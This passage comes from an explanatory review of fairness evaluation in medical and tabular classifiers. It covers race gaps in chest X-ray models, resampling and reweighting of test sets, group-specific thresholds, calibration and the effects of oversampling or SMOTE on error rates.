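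Changing the encoder made little difference to the race gaps. The researchers trained 22 more encoders, some on race-balanced images and some on reports with demographic terms removed, and added one with random weights. None of the 299 resulting models had a significant race gap in AUROC in either hospital. The median race gap in FPR was 0.096 with race-balanced data, 0.089 with the natural mix and 0.093 with random weights. The researchers balanced only the encoders' training data. All the logistic regressions used the same pool of labelled images, so the study does not show what balancing that pool would do.

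### Counting images instead of patients

How Lotfinia and colleagues counted their data also mattered, because many patients had several X-rays. A model that misreads one image of a patient is likely to misread the next, so treating the images as independent makes the data look more informative than they are.

To measure the effect, they shuffled the race labels among patients 100 times, so that any remaining gap came from chance. A sound test should then find a gap significant at the 5% level about 5% of the time.

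| Metric | Resampling patients | Counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| TPR | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| FPR | 5.2% | 52.0% |

An evaluator who counted images would thus have reported an FPR gap in about half of the comparisons between groups that did not really differ. The problem is worst for the metric on which the study's main result depends, so resampling patients is essential.

### How far the X-ray results go

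The models may rank patients better in some races than in others, even though no AUROC gap was significant. In the median model, a race gap in AUROC had to exceed 0.082 in MIMIC-CXR or 0.065 in CheXpert to reach significance, even before correction for multiple tests. The median gap in MIMIC-CXR was 0.060, which exceeds the 0.05 limit in *RISED* but could be mostly noise.

Lotfinia and colleagues also added random noise to the scores of the smallest race group to check how well the test detected real gaps. When the noise created a median AUROC gap of 0.078, the test detected it only 64% of the time. They recommend that future studies set a margin in advance and test whether the groups' AUROCs are equal to within that margin.

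The FPR gaps are much clearer, at about two to three times the size expected by chance, but they could have several causes. Scores might be too high in one group because of how a hospital takes its images. Patients without the finding might also have similar-looking illnesses more often in one group, a difference in case mix. Finally, the study counted a finding as absent if the radiology report did not mention it, so if reports left out real findings more often in one group, some correct detections there would count as false positives.

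The study also did not test whether the result holds for other kinds of model. All 133 models were logistic regressions on fixed encoders, with thresholds chosen by one rule and not for a clinical purpose. The skin and retinal datasets were too small to show whether the result holds for those images, and none of their race, ethnicity or skin-type gaps was significant in any metric.

### Group thresholds, retraining or neither

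Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that developers who find a race gap should examine the threshold for each group before retraining the model. In the worked example, raising group B's threshold by half a standard deviation brings its FPR back to 0.10 and its TPR back to 0.80 without retraining. However, Lotfinia and colleagues did not test group-specific thresholds on their own models.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) supports setting a separate threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on tabular data, mostly American census records, and compared ways of making error rates more equal across groups. Setting group thresholds on the most accurate unconstrained model matched or beat every alternative they tested, including methods that alter the training data or build fairness into training. They did not test images and take no position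 on whether error rates ought to be equal.

Using a separate threshold for each race may also be unlawful where the law forbids treating people differently by race, and it isn't always necessary. Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed a study by Lotter that set a threshold for each X-ray view instead. For one model, the race gap in TPR fell from 0.077 to 0.042 and the gap in FPR from 0.092 to 0.079.

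Retraining makes more sense when the ranking is worse in one group, since no threshold can improve a ranking, but its results have been mixed. Pfohl and colleagues (2020) found that penalizing unequal error rates during training usually lowered AUROC for every group. A penalty for unequal predictions did raise the readmission model's AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69, but results varied widely between datasets.

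Developers may also check a retrained model with a metric that cannot detect unequal error rates at a shared threshold. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes a method that removes signs of demographic attributes from X-rays. The AUROC gap by sex fell from 0.031 to 0.026, while the gap by age did not change. The study infers that the risk of systematically poorer care for any group fell or at least did not rise. That does not follow, because each group's error rates at a shared threshold could have risen or fallen.

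Other researchers argue that unequal error rates need no correction if the scores are calibrated. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, start from the costs of the decision. Treating a patient is worthwhile if their risk is above

harm of treating a negative ÷ (harm of treating a negative + benefit of treating a positive).

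For example, ADNEX's threshold of 10% corresponds to a benefit nine times the harm. The formula does not include prevalence, so if scores are calibrated, the same threshold is best for every group with the same ratio of harm to benefit. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) adds that this ratio can be the same even when one group benefits much less from treatment, if unnecessary treatment also harms that group proportionally less.

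Calibrated scores produce unequal error rates in the running example. Suppose the classifier used each person's group and gave their true probability of being positive. Because positives are rarer in group B, its members would get lower scores than members of group A with the same evidence. At a shared threshold of 0.5, the FPR would be 0.11 in group A and 0.02 in group B, and the TPRs would be 0.81 and 0.51. AUROC would still be 0.93 in both groups, while the xAUCs would be 0.98 and 0.82. Lowering group B's threshold to about 0.14 would equalize the error rates, but the classifier would then flag a person with a 20% risk in group B and not one with a 45% risk in group A.

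*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, objects to equal FPRs because they require a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate, regardless of its members' interests. The paper accepts different thresholds when the decision itself affects the groups differently, for instance if detention harms one group more.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, give an example based on survey data from 18,000 Americans. Patients typically benefit from diabetes screening if their risk is above 1.5%. At that threshold, screening would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes but fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both miss rates 0.7%. They would also screen some white patients who are likely to be harmed more than helped, and deny screening to some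 Asian patients who would benefit.

The argument depends on calibration within each group, which can fail. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left race out of the diabetes model, Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1.15% had an actual risk of nearly 2%. Almost 14% of Asian patients would then miss screening that they could expect to benefit from. Because the score underestimates risk for this group, a separate threshold for the group or a model that includes race would improve decisions. Pfohl and colleagues' 2022 argument also assumes that errors in recording the outcome do not differ between groups and that nothing, such as a shortage of places, restricts the choice of threshold.

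Whether to set a separate threshold for each group depends partly on whether the same score means the same risk in every group. If it does, separate thresholds make error rates more equal by treating people with equal risks differently. If the same score means different risks, separate thresholds can correct for that difference. Lotfinia and colleagues compared AUROC, TPR and FPR but not calibration, so the FPR gaps they found may or may not reflect such a difference.

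## Balancing the test set to see whether prevalence explains a gap

An evaluator can check whether prevalence explains a gap by changing the prevalence in the test data while keeping the classifier fixed. Changing the training data would produce a different classifier. If the gap closes once both groups have the same share of positives, prevalence is a plausible explanation. The check is easy to run, but the meaning of its result depends on how the groups differ.

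### Resampling and reweighting

Resampling builds a new test set from the old one. To bring group B of the running example to 50% prevalence, an evaluator could keep its 100 positive cases and a random 100 of its 900 negatives, but this discards most of the data. Drawing 500 cases of each label with replacement keeps more of the negatives, but each positive appears five times on average. Reweighting has the same effect without random draws, by counting each positive in group B as five cases and each negative as 5/9 of a case. In group A, the weights are 1.25 and 5/6. After reweighting, each group has 400 true positives, 100 missed positives, 50 false positives and 450 true negatives.

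| | Group A, natural | Group B, natural | Group A at 50% | Group B at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

After balancing, the gaps in accuracy, precision, F1 and macro F1 disappear. The TPR, FPR and AUROC stay the same because they don't depend on the number of cases with each label.

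Any common prevalence would close the gaps in this example. At 10%, both groups would have an accuracy of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.59. When the groups' error rates differ, however, the choice of prevalence can determine which group scores higher. In the corrected COMPAS data, the TPR and specificity are about 72% and 55% for Black defendants and 52% and 77% for white defendants. At a common prevalence of 20%, accuracy would be 58% for Black defendants and 72% for white defendants. At 80%, the accuracies would be 69% and 57%, respectively. Balancing to 50% makes them almost equal, so an evaluator who tried only that value would miss how much the error rates differ.

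### Four ways groups can differ

In their 2025 paper on disaggregated evaluation, Pfohl and colleagues work out when this kind of control is valid. They describe each case by its features, label and group, and distinguish data in which the features cause the label from data in which the label causes the features. For example, smoking and high blood pressure contribute to a later heart attack, whereas pneumonia causes the shadow on an X-ray.

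Groups can differ in two simple ways in each direction. The last column of the table gives the variable an evaluator has to balance to remove the gap, assuming the classifier does not use group membership.

| Structure | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Control that removes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features | The chance of a positive label, given the features | Features |
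| Outcome shift | The chance of a positive label, given the features | The mix of features | Neither features nor label |
| Label shift | Prevalence | The features of cases with the same label | Label |
| Presentation shift | The features of cases with the same label | Prevalence | Neither features nor label |

Real groups can also differ in both respects at once, which Pfohl and colleagues call a complex shift. Neither control is enough in that case.

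Of these structures, equalizing prevalence is therefore a sufficient control only under label shift, and only if the classifier ignores group. The running example meets both conditions by construction.

Balancing the test set can go wrong under covariate shift. In an invented example, groups E and F each have 1,000 people, of whom 600 are older in E and 100 are older in F. In both groups, older people have a 60% risk of a disease and younger people a 10% risk. The classifier uses only age and flags everyone who is older, which is the most accurate rule available for either group.

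| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 40% | 15% |
| Accuracy, natural | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy, both at 50% prevalence | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy, both half older and half younger | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Balancing prevalence reverses the gap here. The error rates differ because most positives in group E are older, and therefore flagged, while most positives in group F are younger. Balancing age removes the gap, since the classifier correctly classifies 60% of older people and 90% of younger people in both groups.

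### Why the best possible model performs unequally

The rule in that example is as accurate as its information allows, yet its accuracy differs by 15 points between the groups. Its errors come from people whose features leave the outcome uncertain. At a risk of 60%, even the best guess is wrong 40% of the time, and group E has more people at that risk. More data or a better model would not remove the gap, because it comes from the distribution of risk in each group. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of their structures.

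If a classifier uses group membership, balancing the test set can leave a gap between groups even under label shift. In the running example, the classifier that uses group membership to give each person their true probability has a TPR of 0.81 in group A and 0.51 in group B at a threshold of 0.5. Its accuracy on the natural data is 0.86 in group A and 0.93 in group B. At 50% prevalence, its accuracy is 0.85 in group A and 0.75 in group B, and its F1 is 0.84 and 0.67. An evaluator who trusted the balanced result would conclude that the classifier serves group B badly, although no classifier could give more accurate probabilities from the same evidence.

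When a model is the best possible for each group, the right variable to control for is its score. If a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of being positive in both groups, and likewise for every other score, the model performs equally well, on average, for people in either group who have the same score. Any overall gap must then come from what share of each group has each score. Balancing the score works for such a model in every structure, but it amounts to testing whether the same score means the same risk in every group.

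### A comparison that keeps each group's own prevalence

Pfohl and colleagues do not bring every group to 50%. For each group, they reweight the whole population until it resembles that group in the control variable, then compare the two. Write V for the control variable and a for the group. Each person in the population gets a weight proportional to P(group a | V), the chance that someone with that value of V belongs to the group. The statistic is

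T = performance in group a − weighted performance in the whole population.

In the running example, with the label as the control, group B contains 100 of the 500 positives and 900 of the 1,500 negatives, so each positive gets a weight of 0.2 and each negative a weight of 0.6. The classifier gets 400 positives and 1,350 negatives right overall, so weighted accuracy is (0.2 × 400 + 0.6 × 1,350) ÷ 1,000 = 0.89. Group B's own accuracy is also 0.89, so T is zero. For group A, weighted accuracy and the group's own accuracy are both 0.86. Prevalence therefore accounts for the whole gap, and the comparison doesn't require a hypothetical population in which half of group B is positive.

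These weights also lie between 0 and 1, whereas methods that divide by the probability of belonging to a group can give a few unusual people very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable.

T understates the difference for a large group because the whole population includes that group, so T partly compares the group with itself. The problem becomes extreme when the features reveal group membership. The weights then pick out only the group's own members, and T is close to zero however badly the model performs.

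### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues checked the theory by simulating each structure with two groups and one feature. Each dataset had 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing. For label shift, the prevalence was 50% in one group and 10% in the other. They trained one model without group membership, one with it, and a separate model for each group.

The results generally matched the table of structures. Balancing the label removed the gaps only under label shift, and only for the model without group membership. For that model, balancing the feature removed them only under covariate shift or when the feature almost identified the group. The pattern held for log loss (a measure of the quality of the predicted probabilities), AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and precision. Adding group membership to the model improved its predictions in every structure except covariate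 shift, where group membership added no information beyond the feature.

They then used Californian records from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, to compare six racial and ethnic groups on two tasks. The first, with about 950,000 people, was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Prevalence ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. The second, with about 730,000 people, was to predict whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. Prevalence ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people.

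Nobody knows the true structure of these data, but the controls give some indication. In the income task, balancing features such as occupation, education and working hours explained more of the gaps than it did in the insurance task, and adding group membership as an input improved predictions only a little. That is closer to covariate shift, so equalizing prevalence would probably be the wrong control, even though prevalence differed by 30 points. In the insurance task, adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group, and features did not generally explain the gaps. People with the same recorded features but from different groups had different chances of being insured.

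In the income task, the same score meant a different risk for the "Other" group than for everyone else. This group combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. Neither prevalence nor features would reveal the mismatch between score and risk. Adding group membership to the model did not fix it, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model fitted the group poorly because the group had only 8,910 members.

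### Which fairness criteria survive a change in prevalence

Prevalence also changes outside the test set. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, imagine a hospital that trains a model on 2019 data and makes it satisfy equalized odds. By 2023 the disease has become more common in one group but not in the other. They assume that sick patients in each group still look like that group's earlier sick patients, and healthy patients like its earlier healthy ones. This is a weaker assumption than label shift, because the two groups need not look alike.

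Under that assumption, each group's TPR, FPR and AUROC stay the same at any fixed threshold, so a model that satisfied equalized odds in 2019 still does in 2023. Predictive parity can fail, and so can demographic parity, which requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. That share is

share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

In the running example, the classifier flags 38% of group A and 17% of group B. If group B's prevalence rose from 10% to 25%, the classifier would flag 27.5% of the group, and its precision there would rise from 0.47 to 0.73. The gaps between the groups in share flagged and in precision would both shrink, although the classifier's error rates among sick and healthy people would not change.

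Asiaee and Aryan also prove that when prevalence changes, a classifier better than guessing can satisfy demographic parity both before and after the change only if the changes in the two groups have a specific ratio. When Youden's J is the same in both groups, both prevalences must rise or fall by the same number of percentage points.

In the synthetic experiments, the gap in equalized odds stayed near 0.03 at every level of shift, while the gap in the share flagged grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. The experiments changed prevalence but deliberately held each group's features fixed for a given label, so the results confirm the formulas more than they test the assumption. They don't show whether sick patients would still have the same features after a real rise in disease. An outbreak might bring in milder cases, for example.

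One proposal is to estimate the new prevalences from unlabelled data and reset each group's threshold to restore demographic parity. In one synthetic test, this cut the gap between groups in the share flagged from 0.106 to 0.020 but raised the gap in equalized odds from 0.029 to about 0.15.

The theorem applies to a balanced test set because resampling a group by label alone changes only the group's prevalence. Resampling can therefore close gaps in accuracy, precision and F1, but it can close a gap in the TPR or FPR only by chance.

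### The chest X-ray experiment

The best-known use of a balanced test set came out of a dispute over chest X-rays. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, examined underdiagnosis, in which a model wrongly classifies a sick patient as healthy. The positive class is the label "no finding", so each underdiagnosis counts as a false positive.

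Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, objected that researchers usually create the test set for such studies by splitting one dataset at random. The test set then has the same imbalances as the training set, so differences in age or prevalence can look like bias in the model. Three of the four researchers had made the same argument in a 2022 commentary, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*.

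Glocker and colleagues used the hospital datasets CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with test sets of 38,240 and 55,262 X-rays. White patients supplied more than three-quarters of the images in each. Black patients were younger on average than white patients, at 57 versus 64 years in the CheXpert test set and 61 versus 66 in MIMIC-CXR. "No finding" was more common among Black patients than white patients (11% versus 8% in CheXpert, 36% versus 29% in MIMIC-CXR). Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, was less common among Black patients (33% versus 41% in CheXpert, 17% versus 27% in MIMIC-CXR).

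They trained a neural network on each dataset and set one threshold for all patients, chosen to give an overall FPR of 20%. They then resampled the test sets with replacement so that each race had the same number of images, and controlled for age and for the prevalence of disease in each race.

| | FPR, white | FPR, Black | TPR, white | TPR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert, original | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
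| No finding, CheXpert, balanced | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR, original | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR, balanced | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert, original | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert, balanced | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR, original | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR, balanced | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

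For "no finding", the FPR gap between Black and white patients fell from three points to zero in CheXpert and from six points to one in MIMIC-CXR. For pleural effusion, most of the gaps remained, and the model missed more of the Black patients who had the condition.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other hospital's images and found much the same gaps. They took this as a sign that the test sets were responsible, not the training data. That inference is weaker than the resampling result, because two American hospital datasets could share a bias.

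The study's preprint, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), concludes that the models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The CheXpert figures support this. On the balanced test set, AUROC was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients, and a second type of network had an even larger TPR gap, with 0.68 for Black patients and 0.77 for white patients. In MIMIC-CXR, however, AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients, at 0.90 against 0.89, so their lower FPR and TPR there look like the result of a shift in scores relative to the threshold, not poorer ranking.

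Resampling also made the results look more precise than they were. For "no finding" in CheXpert, the 95% interval for Black patients' TPR narrowed from 0.80–0.88 to 0.80–0.82. The original test set had only 312 such images from Black patients, and drawing them repeatedly adds no information about how the model would perform on new ones.

Balancing the CheXpert test set by race produced a gap between the sexes. The TPR for "no finding" was 0.79 for both sexes in the original test set, but 0.78 for women and 0.82 for men in the balanced one. The researchers did not control for sex, so changing the mix of race, age and disease could also change which men and women were in each class.

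### Why the false positive rates moved

Glocker and colleagues attribute the improvement to statistical differences between the groups in the test set, including prevalence. But equalizing prevalence alone cannot move the FPR for Black patients from 0.25 to 0.21, except by chance. The change must come mainly from the mix of patients within each class, and age is the obvious candidate because the resampling controlled for it. (If the researchers also reset the threshold on the balanced data, that would have pushed every group's rates in the same direction, so it could not account for most of the narrowing.)

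Suppose a model wrongly declares 30% of younger sick patients healthy and 15% of older ones, whatever their race. If half of the sick Black patients are younger but only a fifth of the sick white patients are, the FPR, with "healthy" as the positive label, is 22.5% for Black patients and 18% for white patients. If the sick patients in both groups had the same age mix, the rates would be equal at any prevalence.

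Other evidence suggests that age has this kind of effect. The preprint reports that the network's outputs for younger patients tended towards "no finding". *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a different kind of model on MIMIC images and found that the FPR for "no finding" differed by about 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

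Race, age and prevalence change together in the published results, so these results cannot show how much each contributed. Age is unlikely to explain every race gap in chest X-rays, as Lotfinia and colleagues still found significant FPR gaps within age bands in most of their models.

X-rays do not fit pure label shift. In the preprint, networks trained to recognize a patient's race from the image had AUROCs of 0.95 or higher, so images with the same disease label differ across groups. The disease model's scores for a given label could still be similar across groups if the model does not use the features that reveal race. That has to be checked, and equal TPRs and FPRs across groups would be part of the evidence.

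### What a balanced test set can hide

A gap can still harm patients even when a control explains it. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, about 6,900 X-rays from Black patients showed some finding. At an FPR of 25%, the model would label roughly 410 more of them "no finding" than it would at the white patients' rate of 19%. Being younger doesn't make these patients less sick, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that underdiagnosis leaves people without treatment when they need it most. If the model does badly on young patients, balancing the test set by age removes the race gap from the results, but the model still makes the same errors on those patients.

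Whether a control is fair therefore depends on whether the model's developer should answer for the difference it removes. Differences in occupation and education may explain an income gap between races, but discrimination may have shaped those differences. Asiaee and Aryan warn against using prevalence shift to dismiss legitimate concerns that have other sources.

Another objection is that the balanced population doesn't exist in practice. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) argues that test data must match the population in which a model will be used. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (2024) builds its X-ray test sets with equal numbers of normal and abnormal images and equal representation of each demographic group. That design suits comparisons between groups, but no hospital could expect the same accuracy or precision on its own patients.

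A poor model can also show no gap after balancing. A classifier that flags everyone has an accuracy of 0.50 in both groups of the running example once prevalence is 50%. In groups E and F, the same rule has accuracies of 0.40 and 0.15 on the natural data, and 0.35 in both after balancing for age. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method. If a developer had too few younger people to train on, the model might perform poorly for most members of group F, and the age-balanced comparison would not reveal the problem. Balancing the score has a similar weakness, because a score can correspond to the same risk in both groups while being far less informative than it could be.

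Balancing also doesn't correct wrong labels. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* (2024) notes that poor access to insurance and underdiagnosis can make data misrepresent how common a condition is in vulnerable groups. Suppose that 100 of the 900 people recorded as negative in group B have the disease but were never diagnosed. If the classifier flags 10 of them and 80 of the 800 people who are truly negative, the recorded counts match the running example. The evaluator sees a TPR of 0.80 and, after balancing, no gap in any metric. But the classifier actually finds only 90 of the 200 people in group B who have the disease, a TPR of 0.45.

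The same point about systematic misdiagnosis appears in the preprint of the X-ray study. Resampling cannot correct such misdiagnosis, so someone would have to relabel the images.

Data collection can also make a model miscalibrated, even when every label is right. Pfohl and colleagues examine datasets that are more likely to include some people than others. If inclusion depends only on the features and group that the model uses, the best possible model for the collected data is still calibrated in the full population. If inclusion depends on the outcome, as when a hospital dataset leaves out people who were never sick enough to be admitted, that model is miscalibrated in the full population. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups, and this can't be detected from the collected data.

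### Reporting natural and balanced results together

These objections apply mainly to replacing the natural test set with a balanced one. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using controlled comparisons alongside ordinary evaluation by group, and choosing the controls based on what is known about how the data arose. For the running example, a report would show the natural accuracies and precisions beside the balanced accuracy and the shared TPR and FPR. Readers could then see that prevalence explains the accuracy gap, and that the difference in precision remains for the people the classifier flags.

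The two sets of results can also differ in the other direction. The group-aware version of the example scores seven points higher for group B on the natural data and about ten points higher for group A after balancing. An evaluator could not tell from either figure alone that its probabilities are correct in both groups, so the report also needs a calibration check.

For "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, the FPRs of 25% and 19% on the natural test set estimate how often the hospital's patients would get false positives, and the rates of 21% and 20% on the balanced set suggest where to look for the cause of the gap. Balancing one characteristic at a time would narrow the search. Equalizing prevalence should leave both rates unchanged, and balancing age should then show how much of the gap is associated with age. If age accounts for most of the gap, the next step is to check the model's FPR among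 young patients of every race.

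## Oversampling the minority class in training

Some evaluators balance the training set instead of the test set, and check whether the resulting classifier has the same gaps between groups. Getting a rare label right does little to reduce total error, so a model trained to minimize total error may do worst in the group where that label is rarest. If this causes a gap, balanced training should remove it, and any gap that remains would need another explanation.

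### Copies and synthetic cases

Random oversampling draws minority-class cases from the training data with replacement and adds the copies until both classes are the same size. SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, adds invented cases instead. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, describe how it works. The algorithm takes a minority-class case, finds the most similar cases of the same class (usually five), picks one of these neighbours, and places a new case somewhere on the line between the two:

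new case = case + λ × (neighbour − case), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose one borrower who defaulted earns $30,000 and owes $10,000, and a neighbour who also defaulted earns $40,000 and owes $14,000. If λ is 0.25, the synthetic defaulter earns $32,500 and owes $11,000. The method suits continuous features better than categorical ones such as occupation, which have no intermediate values.

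SMOTE is very widely used. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a November 2026 review by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, reports 34,416 works citing the 2002 paper that introduced the method, half of them outside computer science.

### Balancing classes, groups or both

"Balanced training data" can mean several things. The table shows the number of cases in each cell of the running example after different kinds of oversampling.

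| | A, positive | A, negative | B, positive | B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 400 | 600 | 100 | 900 |
| Groups balanced | 400 | 600 | 100 | 900 |
| Classes balanced overall | 1,200 | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Classes balanced within each group | 600 | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| All four cells equal | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Balancing the group sizes changes nothing here because they are already equal. Balancing the classes overall triples the positives in both groups, which leaves group A with 67% positives and group B with 25%. Only balancing the classes within each group removes the difference in prevalence.

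### What copying does to the learned odds

Take all the people with a particular set of features, and suppose a share π of them are positive. Their odds of being positive are π ÷ (1 − π). If every positive case appears r times in the training data, there are r times as many positives with those features and the same number of negatives. A model that learns the frequencies in its training data therefore learns

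new odds = r × π ÷ (1 − π).

A cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to new odds of 1, and so to original odds of 1 ÷ r. On the original scale, that is a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + r).

Balancing the classes in a group with prevalence p requires r = (1 − p) ÷ p, and the equivalent threshold is then p. In the running example, balancing the classes within each group requires r = 1.5 in group A and r = 9 in group B. If the model can distinguish the groups, a cut-off of 0.5 then acts like a threshold of 0.4 for group A and 0.1 for group B. Balancing the classes overall requires r = 3 for everyone, and the same cut-off then acts like a shared threshold of 0.25.

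Class weights, which make errors on one class count for more during training, change the predicted odds in the same way as oversampling, without adding any cases. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, mentions a model that gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else 1/125. These weights multiply the predicted odds by 124, so an output of 50% would correspond to a risk of 0.8%.

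The derivation assumes that the model learns the probabilities well. It holds only approximately for SMOTE, whose synthetic cases also change the distribution of features in the positive class.

### Effects on each metric

The next table applies these thresholds to the group-aware version of the running example, which gives each person their true probability of being positive. Each cell gives the value for group A, then group B, on natural test data.

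| | No balancing | Classes balanced overall | Classes balanced within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent threshold | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.10 |
| TPR | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.71 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| FPR | 0.11 / 0.02 | 0.23 / 0.06 | 0.14 / 0.14 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.82 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.83 / 0.54 |
| AUROC | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.93 |

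Balancing within each group removes the 30-point gap in TPR and the nine-point gap in FPR, although the model ranks the members of each group exactly as before. It also removes the accuracy gap, but only by lowering group B's accuracy by seven points. The F1 gap grows from 21 points to 28, because the extra false positives in group B lower its precision.

When the classes are balanced overall, the TPR gap narrows to 21 points but the FPR gap doubles to 17, so an evaluator could report that balancing made the model either fairer or less fair.

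Oversampling harms calibration most. After balancing within each group, an output of 50% means a 40% risk in group A and a 10% risk in group B. A member of group B whose true risk is 2% receives an output of about 16%. Anyone who knows r can undo the change by dividing the output odds by r, but this also restores the original error rates at a cut-off of 0.5.

### Evidence from clinical models

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested these effects on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, which was malignant in 20% of them. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling (discarding negatives), random oversampling or SMOTE. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every model.

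At a threshold of 0.5, the standard model trained on the original data had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Balancing the training data had a similar effect to lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the prevalence in the training set. These approaches gave sensitivities of 69% to 75% and specificities of 74% to 78%.

The balanced models' probabilities were far too high, by about the amount the derivation predicts. The training set had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, so r is 4.2 and the log-odds should be too high by ln 4.2 = 1.44. The study's estimates ranged from 1.32 to 1.50. If doctors had referred everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30% for specialist surgery, the balanced models would have done more harm than referring no one, when missed cancers and unnecessary referrals are weighted as that threshold implies.

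The researchers also ran simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and prevalence. Balancing the classes never raised the median AUROC above that of the model trained on the original data, and undersampling often lowered it. At a prevalence of 1%, undersampling a dataset of 2,500 cases leaves only about 50 for training.

Later studies extended these findings beyond logistic regression. Intharah and colleagues report that Carriero and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with several machine-learning algorithms and found that models trained without balancing were at least as well calibrated as balanced models in every scenario. Recalibration could not always correct the balanced models. The review also summarizes *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), which tested random resampling and SMOTE on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000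 patients. Neither method systematically improved ranking, and both consistently worsened calibration.

### When oversampling helps

Oversampling helps some classifiers. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, compared five oversampling methods against no balancing on 73 datasets. Without oversampling, a small neural network had a mean F1 of 0.19 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.30 at a tuned threshold. With SMOTE, its mean F1 was 0.41. The gain over the tuned threshold suggests that SMOTE did more than shift the threshold.

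For CatBoost, a much stronger method that combines many decision trees, the corresponding figures were 0.44, 0.53 and 0.53. Its mean AUROC was 0.89 with or without SMOTE. Oversampling improved its predicted probabilities for positive cases but worsened them for negative ones, making them slightly worse overall.

How researchers choose settings also affects the result. When Elor and Averbuch-Elor chose the settings that scored best on the test data, all the SMOTE variants seemed to help considerably, even with strong classifiers. When they used separate validation data to choose settings, that advantage largely disappeared for the strongest classifiers. Intharah and colleagues found that 35 of the 71 studies in their collection had chosen settings based on results from the evaluation data.

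*Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) criticizes Elor and Averbuch-Elor for coding categories as numbers, which makes SMOTE interpolate between them and produce implausible cases, and for leaving out undersampling and deep generative methods. Its own comparison included such methods, but according to Intharah and colleagues, applying no balancing was still competitive on most of its 13 datasets.

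The main evidence that oversampling helps is a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, which the review also describes. Across 104 datasets, SMOTE raised mean AUROC from 0.86 to 0.90 for support vector machines and from 0.81 to 0.88 for decision trees. But the benchmark did not test strong ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds.

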